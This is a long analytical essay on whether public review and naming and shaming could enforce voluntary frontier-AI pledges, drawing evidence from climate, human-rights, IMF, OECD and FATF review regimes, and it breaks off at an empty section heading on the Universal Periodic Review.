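# Peer review and naming and shaming as evidence on whether reputation can enforce AI pledges

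## The argument that public review could enforce AI pledges

Under pledge and review, each state sets its own commitments and then reports on them for others to examine. In a conventional treaty, states negotiate common obligations and may agree in advance what will happen to a state that breaks them. The term "pledge and review" comes from climate diplomacy. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for industrialised countries, while the Paris Agreement of 2015 let every country write its own. Parties to the Paris Agreement must submit a new national target every five years, but the agreement does not oblige them to meet it. Reporting and review are meant to compensate for the lack of a binding target. Each government publishes data on its emissions and policies, experts and other governments examine the data, and the next round of pledges is supposed to go further than the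 last.

Some writers want a similar arrangement for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies in a few states build these systems. The arrangement could review existing AI pledges, which are public, legally unenforceable commitments by governments or developers about how they will build, test or release advanced AI. A recent example is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which Government.nl published in November 2026. Six governments and ten AI companies had endorsed it, but the United States and China had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

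### Proposals for a Paris-style agreement

The general case for the Paris method predates the AI debate. Slaughter (2015), a former president of the American Society of International Law, conceded that the Paris Agreement "falls woefully short" by the standards of a traditional treaty, but argued that this was its strength. Fixed obligations would be out of date by the time states had agreed on them, and no single set could suit 195 very different countries. In her view, transparency would take the place of courts and sanctions. Journalists, activists, scientists and businesses could publicise successes and failures, and governments would try to outdo one another. The point about obsolescence applies fairly well to AI, since the most capable systems change within months.

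In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, Palacio (2026), a former foreign minister of Spain, applied the model directly to AI. She praised the climate agreement's mix of voluntary commitments, mutual pressure, regular updates and reliable measurement. But her agreement would not rely on reputation alone, and would add several things the climate agreement lacks: common definitions of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, independent testing of dangerous systems, and political bodies able to impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. She argued that where states do not trust one another, testing, limits and verification have to make up for that, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

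*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* stays closer to the Paris model. It argues that a binding global treaty may be out of reach because national interests and technological capacities diverge. It concludes from the literature that imposing goals on states does not increase participation, and that leaving them entirely free to choose their goals does not produce results. It therefore proposes combining voluntary commitments with shared global goals and "peer accountability", phased in over time, with technical assistance for developing countries and separate layers for separate domains of AI. Such a design depends mostly on peer accountability, because that is the main thing that distinguishes the agreement from a collection of public announcements.

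Sceptics doubt that public review could enforce AI pledges. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, called the climate agreement "a meager pact" that took 21 years of conferences to produce, and urged governments to start work on binding, enforceable AI agreements at their next summit. The complaint about the method was already familiar. According to the Los Angeles Times op-ed *The Paris agreement got the logic of climate action all wrong* (2017), no standards governed the national pledges, governments could change them at will, and countries faced no penalty for falling short. Perlo also cited continued warming, which is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not show what emissions would have been without the agreement.

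Some proposals are more demanding than pledge and review. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, surveyed proposals made since 2023 and found that those who want risk thresholds and rules for AI development mainly want treaties to enforce them. They propose a threshold for the computation used to train a model, above which a network of government safety institutes would audit the developer and could order a pause. In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The advantage of pledge and review over these proposals is that reluctant governments might join, though joining would not guarantee that they kept their pledges.

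### The four premises

Reputational enforcement means that parties keep a commitment only because breaking it would lose them standing, trust or support, not because of legal or material sanctions agreed in advance. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the Paris climate agreement as working this way, with members facing a political expectation to raise their contributions and risking a reputational backlash if they do not. The conclusion that the same mechanism could enforce AI pledges depends on four premises.

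1. Review reveals whether a state kept its pledge.
2. A revealed breach costs the government something.
3. The cost is large enough to change what the government does.
4. The same would hold for frontier AI.

A little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the probability that review exposes a breach, *C* the loss the government suffers if that happens, and *G* what it gains by breaking the pledge. A government that weighs only these things will keep its pledge when

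*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose a government that breaks its pledge has a one-half chance of being exposed, and exposure would do it 10 units of harm. The expected harm from a breach is then 5. The government keeps the pledge if it would gain 4 by breaking it, but breaks it if it would gain 8, even though the review is just as good and the embarrassment just as painful. Real governments are less tidy than this, since ministries disagree and leaders misjudge how others will react. Still, the example shows the difference between criticism that hurts a government and criticism that hurts enough to make it keep a pledge, which the word "accountability" tends to blur.

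Reviewers can identify a breach only if the pledge is specific. They can check a promise to let outside testers examine every new model before its release, but not a promise to develop AI "responsibly". They also need access to the facts, which may be harder to get for AI than for emissions or budgets. Palacio warns that the technology's output is hard to verify.

A revealed breach hurts a government only if someone whose support it needs hears of the breach and minds. But as Harvard International Review points out, states may hesitate to punish others for missing their targets because doing so would draw attention to their own failures. Even when a breach would hurt a government, the harm has to outweigh the gain from breaking the promise to deter it, and that gain varies enormously from one subject to another. A government has much less to gain from filing a report late than from keeping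 a military programme it promised to abandon.

That variation is the main reason to treat the step to frontier AI as a separate premise. According to Palacio, the United States and China each believe that falling behind in AI would leave them militarily, economically or politically vulnerable, so the gain from a breach could be very large. Perlo also thinks the climate analogy is imperfect, because disputes over emissions never involved national security rivalry of this kind and because a few countries control the most advanced computing resources. More generally, Villalobos and Maas found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of treaty design for AI, that many proposals for new AI institutions rest on "relatively light and unreflexive analogies" with existing ones. A good record in human rights or economic policy would therefore support the conclusion about AI only if the conditions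 that produced that record are also present for AI.

The case for pledge and review does not rest only on the four premises. Slaughter's points about flexibility and wide participation could hold even if criticism never enforced a pledge. Enforcement also would not guarantee a good outcome, because a government can protect itself from criticism by promising very little.

### Who does the criticising

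People use "peer review", "monitoring" and "naming and shaming" almost interchangeably in this debate. The terms cover at least four different activities, and evidence about one is poor evidence about another.

In peer review, states examine another state's conduct and usually publish recommendations. The reviewers are diplomats or officials acting for their governments, which gives their words political weight but also means that their governments' alliances and quarrels can influence what they say. The state under review often takes a turn as a reviewer too.

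In expert review, experts rather than other governments assess a state's conduct. In one form, independent specialists serve in a personal capacity, as members of UN human rights committees do, and judge a state's report against a legal text. They have less reason than diplomats to trade favours, but they don't have a government's power behind them, and they may depend heavily on what the state and its critics choose to tell them.

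Surveillance by an organisation's staff is also expert review, but it works differently enough to need separate treatment. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example, are permanent employees who follow a country between visits and regularly talk to its officials in confidence. They get information that someone questioning the officials in public would not, but they also have a relationship to protect, and their employer answers to the governments they assess.

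Finally, naming and shaming means publicly identifying a state as a violator so that it faces consequences for the violation. Governments, campaigners and newspapers can all do this without a formal procedure or the target's consent. The other three activities may involve no shaming. Reviewers can praise, advise or ask polite questions, and some believe they learn more that way. But a review often supplies the facts that campaigners then publicize. If the government changes course afterward, it can be hard to tell whether the review or the publicity was responsible.

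### Five regimes that already work this way

Five international review systems offer evidence on the premises about exposure, reputational harm and conduct. The Universal Periodic Review examines the human rights record of every UN member. The UN treaty bodies are committees that each oversee one human rights treaty. Article IV consultations are the IMF's regular, required reviews of its members' economies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, reviews its members' policies in many fields; its reviews of economic policy and the prosecution of foreign bribery matter most here. The UN climate regime reviews countries' reports on their emissions and pledges.

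| Regime | Who reviews | How often | What becomes public | Can the reviewed state block the report? | What follows a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Periodic Review | Other UN member states | About every four and a half to five years | The state's report, UN summaries of other information, all recommendations and the state's replies | No, but it decides which recommendations to accept and which only to note | Questions at the next review |
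| UN human rights treaty bodies | Committees of independent experts | Every few years; the interval varies by treaty | The state's report and the committee's findings, known as concluding observations | No, though it can delay a review by reporting late | A request for written follow-up on selected points |
| IMF Article IV consultations | IMF staff, whose report the Fund's Executive Board then discusses | Usually every year | The staff report and a summary of the Board's views, if the member consents | Yes, by refusing consent to publication | Renewed advice at the next consultation |
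| OECD peer reviews | Officials of other governments, with the OECD's staff | Economic surveys about every two years; bribery reviews several years apart | A report with recommendations | Economic surveys: it helps to settle the text. Bribery reviews: no | Further review; for bribery, also public statements and high-level missions |
| UN climate regime | Expert teams, then other governments in a question session | Every two years for most countries | The state's report, the experts' report and a record of the session | No, but it can comment on the experts' draft | Advice and help with reporting |

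None of the five attaches a fine or a trade sanction to a bad review, so they can be used to test reputational enforcement. The mildest may be the climate regime, whose compliance committee must by its own terms be non-adversarial and non-punitive. Slaughter thought it sounded "more like a support group than a disciplinary committee". The IMF does attach conditions to its loans, but a country that owes it nothing goes through the same consultation.

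These review systems differ in how closely they match a future AI agreement. Only the climate regime is a full pledge-and-review system. In the Universal Periodic Review, a government comes close to writing its own pledges by choosing among others' recommendations. The treaty bodies and the OECD's bribery reviews examine legal obligations that states accepted by ratifying a convention. The IMF's staff judge policy largely on its economic merits, whether or not the government promised anything.

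### Compliance and effect

Compliance means that conduct matches the promise, while effect means that the review changed conduct. Advocates of review often mistakenly cite compliance as proof of effect, and critics make the opposite mistake when they treat every missed target as proof that review is useless.

China joined the Kyoto Protocol but, as Perlo notes, had no obligation to reduce its emissions, because the agreement exempted developing countries. It could therefore comply however much coal it burned. A government that writes its own pledge can similarly comply without changing its plans, by promising what it already intended to do.

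Public review can change a government's behavior even if the government doesn't fully comply with its pledge. For example, a government might promise to publish safety tests of ten AI models but publish only six, and critics might denounce it for the missing four. If it would have published none without public review, the review led to six sets of results, even though the government broke its promise.

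The premise that reputational damage from exposure changes conduct is a claim about the effect of review, which is much harder to measure than compliance. Measuring compliance takes only the text of the pledge and a record of what the government did, while measuring effect requires an estimate of what the same government would have done without review.

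## How outside criticism can cost a government something

If review shows that a government has broken a pledge, other governments may trust it less, voters or courts at home may punish it, and banks, investors or donors may withhold money. Its officials may also lose standing among their foreign colleagues.

### Trust between governments

Much of the theory concerns future agreements. In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that self-interested governments may follow rules they would rather break, partly because they fear retaliation and partly because they want others to keep trusting them. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, distinguish these motives. Retaliation comes from the injured party, while reputational loss comes from others who revise their opinion of the offender. If fear of retaliation explains why governments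 keep their promises, publicising breaches more widely will do little to improve compliance.

Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, described how breaking a promise would damage a government's reputation. When a government is known for keeping its word, others believe its promises and offer more in return for them. If it breaks one, other governments lower their estimate of how much it will give up to keep its word, and they offer less next time.

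How much trust a government loses by breaking a promise depends on what others expected of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that others expect a government with a good reputation to keep a promise until the burden of doing so reaches 10 units, and one with a bad reputation to give up at 4. If both break a promise whose burden is 7, only the first loses trust, because others already expected the second to break it. Likewise, no government loses trust when the temptation to break a promise is so great that everyone expected the breach.

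A government also earns no trust by promising what it would have done anyway. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho agree not to invade each other. A pledge a government writes for itself can be just as easy to keep.

### Separate reputations

Downs and Jones doubt that breaking a promise in one field does much damage to a state's reputation in another. They note that the same state often has a good record under some treaties and a poor one under others. They explain that the difficulty of keeping a promise changes over time, and that different pressures affect different agreements. A recession makes it harder to keep tariffs low but may not affect compliance with a pesticide treaty.

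Other governments can therefore learn from a breach only about agreements that face similar pressures and that the offender values no more than the one it broke. A government that breaks a minor fishing treaty has not shown that it would abandon a military alliance. Downs and Jones point out that the United States was behind on its UN dues while paying its NATO bills, and that officials in each organisation judged it by its payments to their own organisation. On this view, a government could drop a promise to publish AI safety tests and still find willing partners for a trade agreement.

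States sometimes punish a breach in one field by withdrawing cooperation in another, but Downs and Jones classify this as coercion. Governments that restrict trade with a human rights violator choose trade because the penalty will hurt there, not because they now expect the violator to cheat on trade. Some government has to decide to impose that penalty and bear the expense, whereas a loss of trust is supposed to follow without any such decision.

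Guzman replied that reputation still matters when a state has a separate one in each area, because a state with a good name in trade has a reason to protect it, whatever it does about the environment. That is right, but he accepted that a state with a poor environmental record may have little reason to worry about its next environmental breach. In a later book he compared reputational damage to ripples on a lake, strongest at the point of impact and weaker further out. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, thought even this was too general. If voters elect a Green party, other governments may expect the country to break trade rules that restrict environmental regulation but to keep its environmental treaties more faithfully than before.

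A pair of survey experiments from late 2016 suggests that violating one treaty can reduce confidence that a government will keep others. About 1,100 Americans read that South Korea had signed a treaty with the United States on the humane treatment of prisoners of war. Those who then read that South Korea had violated it put the chance that it would keep a new treaty, on protecting historical artefacts in wartime, 23 percentage points lower than those who read that it had complied. People who had read of the violation were less distrustful of treaties on less closely related subjects. Their confidence was about 5 points higher for the artefacts treaty than for a new treaty on prisoners, and another 10 points higher for a treaty on tariffs. Some of that difference may exist because people think tariff promises are easier to keep.

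In the other half of the experiment, 1,000 South Koreans predicted how Americans would react. They expected Americans to be about as suspicious over tariffs as over artefacts, so they feared that the damage would spread further than it seems to have done. These were ordinary citizens judging an invented case between two close allies, and diplomats may reason differently. But if leaders make the same mistake, they may keep promises to avoid losses they would not have suffered.

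*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that sceptics count only one kind of harm to a violator, its exclusion from future treaties. A state that breaks a security commitment also signals a lack of restraint, and others may treat it as a threat. This could harm the state much more than exclusion from a treaty, but it arises only where the broken promise affects other states' safety.

### Leaders with short terms

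Brewster's main objection is that the government of the day decides whether to break a promise, but the state suffers the loss of reputation. A broken promise may harm a country for decades, but a leader with two years left in office has reason to consider only what happens in those two years. Leaders who care about their party's future look a little further ahead, though parties also have elections to win. A dictator who faces a revolt may also be thinking only about the next few months.

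New governments can also repair the damage. Brewster's example is the American treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay under President George W. Bush. The next administration could restore trust fairly easily if foreign governments blamed the views of Bush's administration, but it would take much longer if they blamed the freedom that the American constitution gives any president in wartime. In the second case, however, no single president could do much to improve or harm the country's reputation, so none would have much reason to let it affect a decision.

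She also points out a problem specific to agreements on shared dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. The usual penalty for a bad reputation is exclusion from future agreements, but these agreements need the offender to take part. Shutting a large polluter out of the next climate treaty would do more harm than its original breach.

These arguments weaken the case that governments will keep their pledges for the sake of future agreements. They apply less to people who can react within months and have no treaty to protect.

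### Voters and courts

Voters can punish a government for breaking a promise only if they learn of the breach, care about it and have some power over the government. Xinyuan Dai argues in *Why Comply?* (2005) that a group that wants the promise kept will get its way more often if it has many votes and can find out what the government is doing. An international review helps such a group mainly by supplying facts that campaigners and opposition parties could not easily collect themselves.

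Michael Tomz's survey experiments, published in 2007 and 2008, suggest that some voters care about the promise itself. Americans were less willing to back a policy when they learned that it would violate a treaty. But their answers are weak evidence that breaking a foreign policy pledge would lose a government an election, because voters also weigh prices, jobs and other issues. Voters may also rally behind their government when foreigners criticize it.

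Pressure through the courts depends less on public interest and more on law. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Beth Simmons argued that ratified human rights treaties gave citizens grounds for lawsuits and a cause to organise around, with the greatest effect in countries that were neither stable democracies nor firm dictatorships. Judges may be able to apply a ratified treaty but usually can't apply a voluntary pledge, so this part of the human rights evidence is a poor guide to pledges that nobody can enforce in court.

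Pressure from home and from abroad may also work better together. Research summarised by OpenGlobalRights examined more than 400 actions by human rights organisations aimed at governments in roughly 130 states between 1992 and 2004. Public criticism by these organisations had no measurable benefit on its own. Rights improved where it coincided with the presence of many such organisations inside the country or, more importantly, with pressure from other governments, international bodies or prominent outsiders. The researchers took this as support for the reputational argument, but it fits equally well with the idea that governments respond only to powerful critics.

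### Banks, investors and donors

The most closely studied case of financial pressure involves the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that issues non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It reviews countries' laws and enforcement and publishes lists of those that fall short. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that international banks moved resources away from listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing.

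Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022), traces how a listing leads to reform. Banks treat a listing as a sign of risk, so businesses in the listed country fear losing access to foreign money and lobby their government to pass the laws that FATF wants. In the Philippines and Thailand, industry groups pressed for reform because they feared the lists. If this is right, the method avoids most of the objections above, because the banks don't have to care whether a government is honest in general, and the lobbying begins while the same leaders are still in office.

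Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, reworked the analysis and got results that cast doubt on the market explanation, that listing drives money away. The original estimate implied that listing cut a country's cross-border bank liabilities by about 14 per cent, but gaps in the economic statistics had left only ten of 47 listed countries in the sample. With a simpler model that covers all 47, the estimated fall is about 2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One plausible reason is that banks can buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, so a list of countries adds little to what they know.

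Collin, Cook and Soramäki found in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* that countries on FATF's "grey list", which is for less serious failings, were more likely to see a decline in payments from other countries with weak controls. But they found little sign of an effect on trade.

Governments still changed their laws. They may have been responding more to a feared loss than to an actual one, much as the South Koreans in the survey overestimated American distrust. Fear is enough to deter a breach while it lasts, but it is less reliable than a real penalty because governments can watch what happens to other listed countries and may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. FATF also tells governments, in its standards, to make their banks apply extra checks to business with listed countries, so the lists are harsher than published criticism alone.

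Rankings offer a milder test. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which compared countries' business regulations. Governments changed rules to improve their position, and India set up a long campaign across several ministries to climb the table. Most of the reforms were ones that a government hoping to attract investors might want anyway. The index also showed that data irregularities are a risk when a ranking matters. The World Bank abandoned it in 2021 after finding them in the data for several countries.

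Aid donors can react too. In *The Cost of Shame* (2009), James Lebovic and Erik Voeten studied how aid changed after the UN Commission on Human Rights, the predecessor of today's Human Rights Council, condemned a country. Aid from international organisations, and from the World Bank in particular, fell substantially, but aid given directly by individual governments did not fall overall. Condemnation therefore cost countries money mostly where an international institution controlled the aid, and only if they depended on it.

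### Standing among colleagues

Officials who meet the same foreign counterparts year after year may come to value those counterparts' good opinion. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston described praise and status as the rewards, and embarrassment and isolation as the punishment. His evidence came from China's participation in security institutions from the 1980s onwards. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 although its military had reasons to want more tests. Johnston argued that China's leaders did not want the country to be seen as having blocked an agreement.

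Embarrassment is the hardest channel of influence to isolate, because a government that dislikes standing alone may care about its status or may expect isolation to harm it later. The people who feel the embarrassment are also often not the people who decide. A diplomat criticised in Geneva, for example, still has to persuade a ministry of defence or finance at home.

### When the expected loss deters a breach

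The condition for keeping a pledge was *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of exposure, *C* the loss that follows and *G* the gain from the breach. Since exposure hurts only if someone responds, *C* has two parts. Let *r* be the chance that someone who matters reacts once the breach is public, and *L* the loss that the reaction inflicts on those in power. Review then deters a breach when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *G*.

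If several groups might react, their values of *r* × *L* add up. All four quantities are leaders' estimates, so a feared loss can deter as well as a real one.

Some evidence suggests that *p* matters by itself. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool* reported a study of human rights monitoring around the world from 1976 to 2017. Torture was about 60 per cent less common at very high levels of monitoring than at very low ones, while episodes of shaming had no effect. The study's author reasons that a government which goes ahead with repression has already accepted the criticism it will bring, so monitoring helps by deterring abuses before they begin. Countries with many journalists and campaigners probably differ in other ways too, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

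Governments try to reduce *r* and *L*. Morse and Pratt (2019) write that an accused state first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident, and then plays down its seriousness or promises to follow the rules in future. Their examples are Sweden and Israel, both accused of breaking the international ban on torture.

The figures below are invented to show how the condition works. They compare a great power with a small state that depends on aid.

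| Illustrative values | Small aid-dependent state | Great power |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure (*p*) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that someone who matters reacts (*r*) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss if they react (*L*) | 40 | 40 |
| Expected loss (*p* × *r* × *L*) | 16 | 4 |
| Gain from breach (*G*) | 10 | 50 |
| Result | Keeps the pledge | Breaks the pledge |

A great power can hide more than a small state can, and fewer governments or lenders can risk punishing it. Downs and Jones likewise expected small and developing states to suffer heavily for their breaches, at least in fields such as trade, where partners can shut a country out.

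Accounting for Brewster's point about short terms can reverse the small state's decision. If half of the loss would fall after its leader leaves office, the leader's expected loss drops from 16 to 8, which is less than the gain of 10.

For the great power, better review makes little difference. If exposure were certain, the expected loss would rise only from 4 to 8. Even if a reaction were certain too, the loss of 40 would be smaller than the gain of 50. But at the original expected loss of 4, the same great power would keep a minor pledge if it could gain only 3 by breaking it. This is what Guzman meant when he wrote that reputation "acts at the margin." It can decide a close case, but stronger interests can outweigh it.

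## What it takes to show that a review changed conduct

Leaders do not publish their estimates of *p*, *r*, *L* and *G*, so researchers have to infer a review's effect from what governments do. One common measure is the implementation rate, the share of recommendations that a government carried out. Another is the correlation between the criticism a government received and its later behaviour. Both can greatly overstate or understate the review's effect, as the examples below show using invented figures.

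### Why implementation rates and correlations mislead

Critics usually choose which governments to criticise based on their past conduct. Suppose one state holds 50 political prisoners and another holds 5. Reviewers criticise only the first, which frees 10 people as a result. It still holds 40, eight times as many as the other, so simply comparing the two states after the review makes criticism look useless or even harmful.

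Comparing the first state with its own past can lead to the opposite mistake. If it normally holds about 30 prisoners and critics spoke up after an unusually bad year, the number would probably have fallen back towards 30 anyway. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the criticised states differed from the rest before any review. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, notes that it distorts both statistical comparisons and the choice of countries for case studies. Treaties pose a similar problem because governments may ratify them when they already intend to comply.

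Selection also affects promises, because a government in the Universal Periodic Review chooses which recommendations to accept and which only to note, and agrees to carry out only those it accepts. Suppose a government accepts 60 of 100 recommendations and carries out 45 of them, an implementation rate of 75 per cent. If it had already planned 40 of those 45 reforms, the review produced at most 5. If it had accepted only those 40, its rate would have been 100 per cent even though the review changed nothing.

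The government's own report is often the only record of implementation. If an outside check found that 15 of the 45 reforms were laws nobody applied or committees that never met, the implementation rate would fall from 75 to 50 per cent. Missing reports can also mislead. If ten governments promise a reform and only the six that carried it out report back, every report describes a success, although four governments did nothing.

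Independent monitoring avoids relying on the government's word, but closer monitoring also uncovers more abuse, so recorded cases can rise while actual abuse falls. Suppose the police torture 100 people a year and monitors learn of 20 cases. After a review, the government lets inspectors into its prisons. The police now torture 80 people a year, but monitors learn of half the cases, so the recorded total doubles from 20 to 40.

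Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that something similar had happened worldwide. The usual indicators of political repression, which researchers derive from reports by monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department, had shown no improvement in 35 years. Fariss attributed this to a change in the "standard of accountability", which is what monitors expect of a state before they consider it respectful of human rights. Monitors were looking harder and in more places, and classifying more acts as abuse. Moore wrote in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture* that governments had cut back on the worst abuses under pressure, and that monitors had then turned to less extreme ones. When Fariss allowed the standard to change over time in his statistical model, respect for human rights appeared to have improved.

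Earlier researchers had found that countries that ratified agreements such as the Convention against Torture became more likely to abuse human rights than countries that had not. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), Fariss made the same adjustment for stricter monitoring and found that ratification was associated with better conduct.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed the adjustment in 2018. They questioned whether the standard had changed, and whether mass killings belong on the same scale of repression as other abuses. Their own models showed no improvement. Fariss replied in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019) that they had looked for the change in the wrong place, examining how academics turn published reports into scores rather than how monitors produce the reports.

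Even if Fariss is right, adjusting for a standard that rises everywhere would not remove the distortion when a review brings extra monitors to one country. An AI agreement that required companies to report dangerous incidents could have the same problem, because recorded incidents might rise while the companies were becoming more careful.

### When the threat of criticism does the work

Criticism may also have its main effect before anyone delivers it. Suppose ten governments are tempted to crush a protest movement. Seven hold back because they expect an outcry, and three go ahead and ignore the condemnation that follows. A researcher who studies only the condemnations will find three failures and no successes, although fear of criticism prevented seven crackdowns.

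Kaire (2024), in *Get the word out*, argued that studies often find that shaming achieves little because they miss its deterrent effect. Governments that hold back for fear of criticism commit no abuse and attract no criticism, so they look the same in the data as governments that never considered abuse. An OpenGlobalRights account of this research gives the Zapatista uprising of 1994 as an example. The Mexican army had surrounded the rebels, a small guerrilla group seeking political inclusion for indigenous people. The government had a long history of repression, but according to this account it negotiated because journalists and campaigners around the world were watching. A single case cannot rule out other reasons for negotiating.

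Kaire used monitoring to measure the threat of shaming, reasoning that governments expect more criticism where more people are documenting abuses. Torture was much rarer in heavily monitored countries, while actual episodes of shaming had no effect. About 85 per cent of countries saw statistically significant improvements as monitoring increased. Torture designed to escape detection was also less common, which is some evidence that governments had not simply become better at hiding it.

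The bias Fariss described makes Kaire's result more persuasive, because closer monitoring should have uncovered more torture. But other differences between heavily and lightly monitored countries could explain part of the result.

If Kaire is right, condemning abusive governments can restrain others even if it reforms none of those condemned. Critics would have to keep condemning abuses, since a threat that is never carried out will eventually stop deterring anyone. The argument can also be used to excuse any failure, because someone can always claim that other, unidentified governments were deterred. To support the argument, researchers need to show that abuse is rarer where the threat of condemnation is greater, as Kaire tried to do.

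### What each research design can show

Researchers use five main designs to study the effects of peer review and of naming and shaming. Reviews held in random order provide the best evidence that review changed a government's conduct, followed in order by case tracing, panel regressions, survey and laboratory experiments, and perception surveys.

In 2007 the UN Human Rights Council held a lottery to set the order in which states would undergo the Universal Periodic Review, with some exceptions. States reviewed in a given year should therefore resemble those still waiting, apart from chance differences. If the two groups then behave differently, the review is the likely cause. Schmidt used this lottery to study how governments deal with past abuses.

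Since every state is eventually reviewed, a lottery can show only the effect of being reviewed in one year rather than another. It cannot show how governments would behave without reviews. Schmidt also looked for changes in the three years before and after each review, which could reveal early preparation but not a fear of criticism that restrains governments all the time. An AI agreement could schedule its own reviews by lottery, but so few states build frontier AI that it would be hard to tell the effect of review from chance differences between them.

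In case tracing, researchers follow one decision through minutes, letters and interviews to find out who used a review's findings and what happened next. *The Universal Periodic Review* (2026), for example, examines the review's place in the British executive, legislature and judiciary. If a minister dropped a plan because of a reviewer's question, the records might show it, whereas annual statistics would not. That is why case tracing ranks above panel regressions here, although it cannot show how often reviews change decisions.

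Case tracing is harder when several pressures occur at once. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Effect of Naming And Shaming on Mass Atrocities and Closely-Related Outcomes* describes the aftermath of a massacre in Guinea in September 2009, when security forces killed more than 150 people at a stadium. American officials publicly blamed the junta's leader, Moussa Dadis Camara. The European Union and two African organisations imposed sanctions, and the International Criminal Court began looking into the crimes. In December, Camara was injured in an assassination attempt and left the country, and Guinea held elections in 2010. Public condemnation may have helped, but we can't tell how much from the order of events.

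**Panel regressions** compare many countries over many years and adjust for measured differences such as income, population and civil war. They can show whether conduct tends to improve after criticism. But they cannot adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a new leader's private plans, so selection effects may remain.

The results also depend on how researchers count criticism. OpenGlobalRights' *Shaming and blaming* explains that Amanda Murdie and David Davis used Reuters reports as the data for their study of more than 400 actions by human rights organisations. The study would therefore miss any campaign that Reuters did not cover. It found no improvement from shaming alone, while *Sticks and Stones* (Hafner-Burton, 2008) found that some abuses increased after shaming.

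**Survey and laboratory experiments.** Experimenters randomly assign what each participant reads or which rules apply in a game, so they can be fairly sure what caused a difference in responses. The experiment in which Americans read about South Korea breaking a treaty had this strength. Such experiments are good evidence about whether people mind a broken promise, but they rank low here because they don't measure government conduct and their participants don't face the pressures a cabinet does.

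**Perception surveys.** Researchers can also ask diplomats, officials or campaigners whether review works. The answers may show which criticism participants take seriously, but they can only guess what would have happened without the review and may overrate work they took part in. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann, 2015) reports a survey of staff at liberal political foundations and their partner organisations. Respondents expected domestic criticism to have more effect if a European Union government repeated it. The survey recruited people through other participants, and Kinzelbach and Lehmann did not treat its results as conclusive.

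Some researchers combine designs. Rochelle Terman described in Public Seminar how she used international data, survey experiments and a case study of criticism aimed at Iran. Combining designs is most useful when they have different weaknesses. For instance, an experiment can test whether people react to criticism as a theory predicts, and international data can then show whether governments behave accordingly.

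### A synthesis of 23 reports

Decades of research have produced little agreement on whether public criticism works. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Naming and shaming* brought together 23 reports on whether such criticism helps prevent mass atrocities. Only two measured its effect on mass atrocities. The other 21 measured related outcomes, such as killings of civilians, human rights violations and the return of conflict. The findings were mixed, and the museum found limited evidence about what makes shaming more effective.

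Some of the studies disagree about when shaming works. As Kinzelbach and Lehmann recount, James Franklin analysed about 850 events in Latin America between 1981 and 1995 and found that governments reduced repression after criticism only if they were economically vulnerable. Murdie and Davis found similar effects in economically weak and strong states. According to Peace Science Digest's *Identifying the Most Effective Form of Intervention to Mitigate Mass Atrocities*, another study found that shaming appeared to make atrocities less severe when the victims were political opponents, but not when they were killed for their ethnic identity.

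An earlier edition of the museum's synthesis, covering 19 reports, rated the evidence as "moderate" for only one success factor, shaming by an international organisation. Under the museum's *Methodology Overview* (2024), a study linking a factor to greater success added 1 point if it measured mass atrocities and half a point if it measured a related outcome. Contrary findings subtracted the same amounts, and null or mixed findings pulled the total towards zero. Any total above 1 and up to 3 counted as moderate, so two favourable studies could be enough.

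This method gives small and large studies the same weight and does not adjust for their quality. The museum acknowledged that experts on systematic reviews generally advise against it, but judged the studies too different to combine their results statistically. It also noted that virtually all research on tools for preventing atrocities is observational, meaning that researchers did not control who received the treatment.

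Kinzelbach and Lehmann reached a more favourable conclusion from much of the same literature, finding "robust academic evidence" that shaming can improve human rights. The museum's 23 reports are not all independent tests, because they include this paper, which is largely a review of other research, including several studies that the museum counted separately.

The two syntheses also address different questions. A few successes are enough to show that shaming *can* work, but the museum wanted to know whether it generally does.

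Most of this research concerns governments that critics singled out for serious abuses. Regular reviews also cover governments with good records, which may have less to change. Selection bias is easier to account for in these reviews because they follow a fixed timetable, whether or not a government has behaved badly.

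## The Universal Periodic Review and its record

The UN Human Rights Council began the Universal Periodic Review in 2008, two years after it replaced the Commission on Human Rights. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, had warned of the Commission's "credibility deficit". Critics said its members chose their targets for political reasons, and reformers hoped that reviewing every country on the same terms would end this.

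### One review from start to finish

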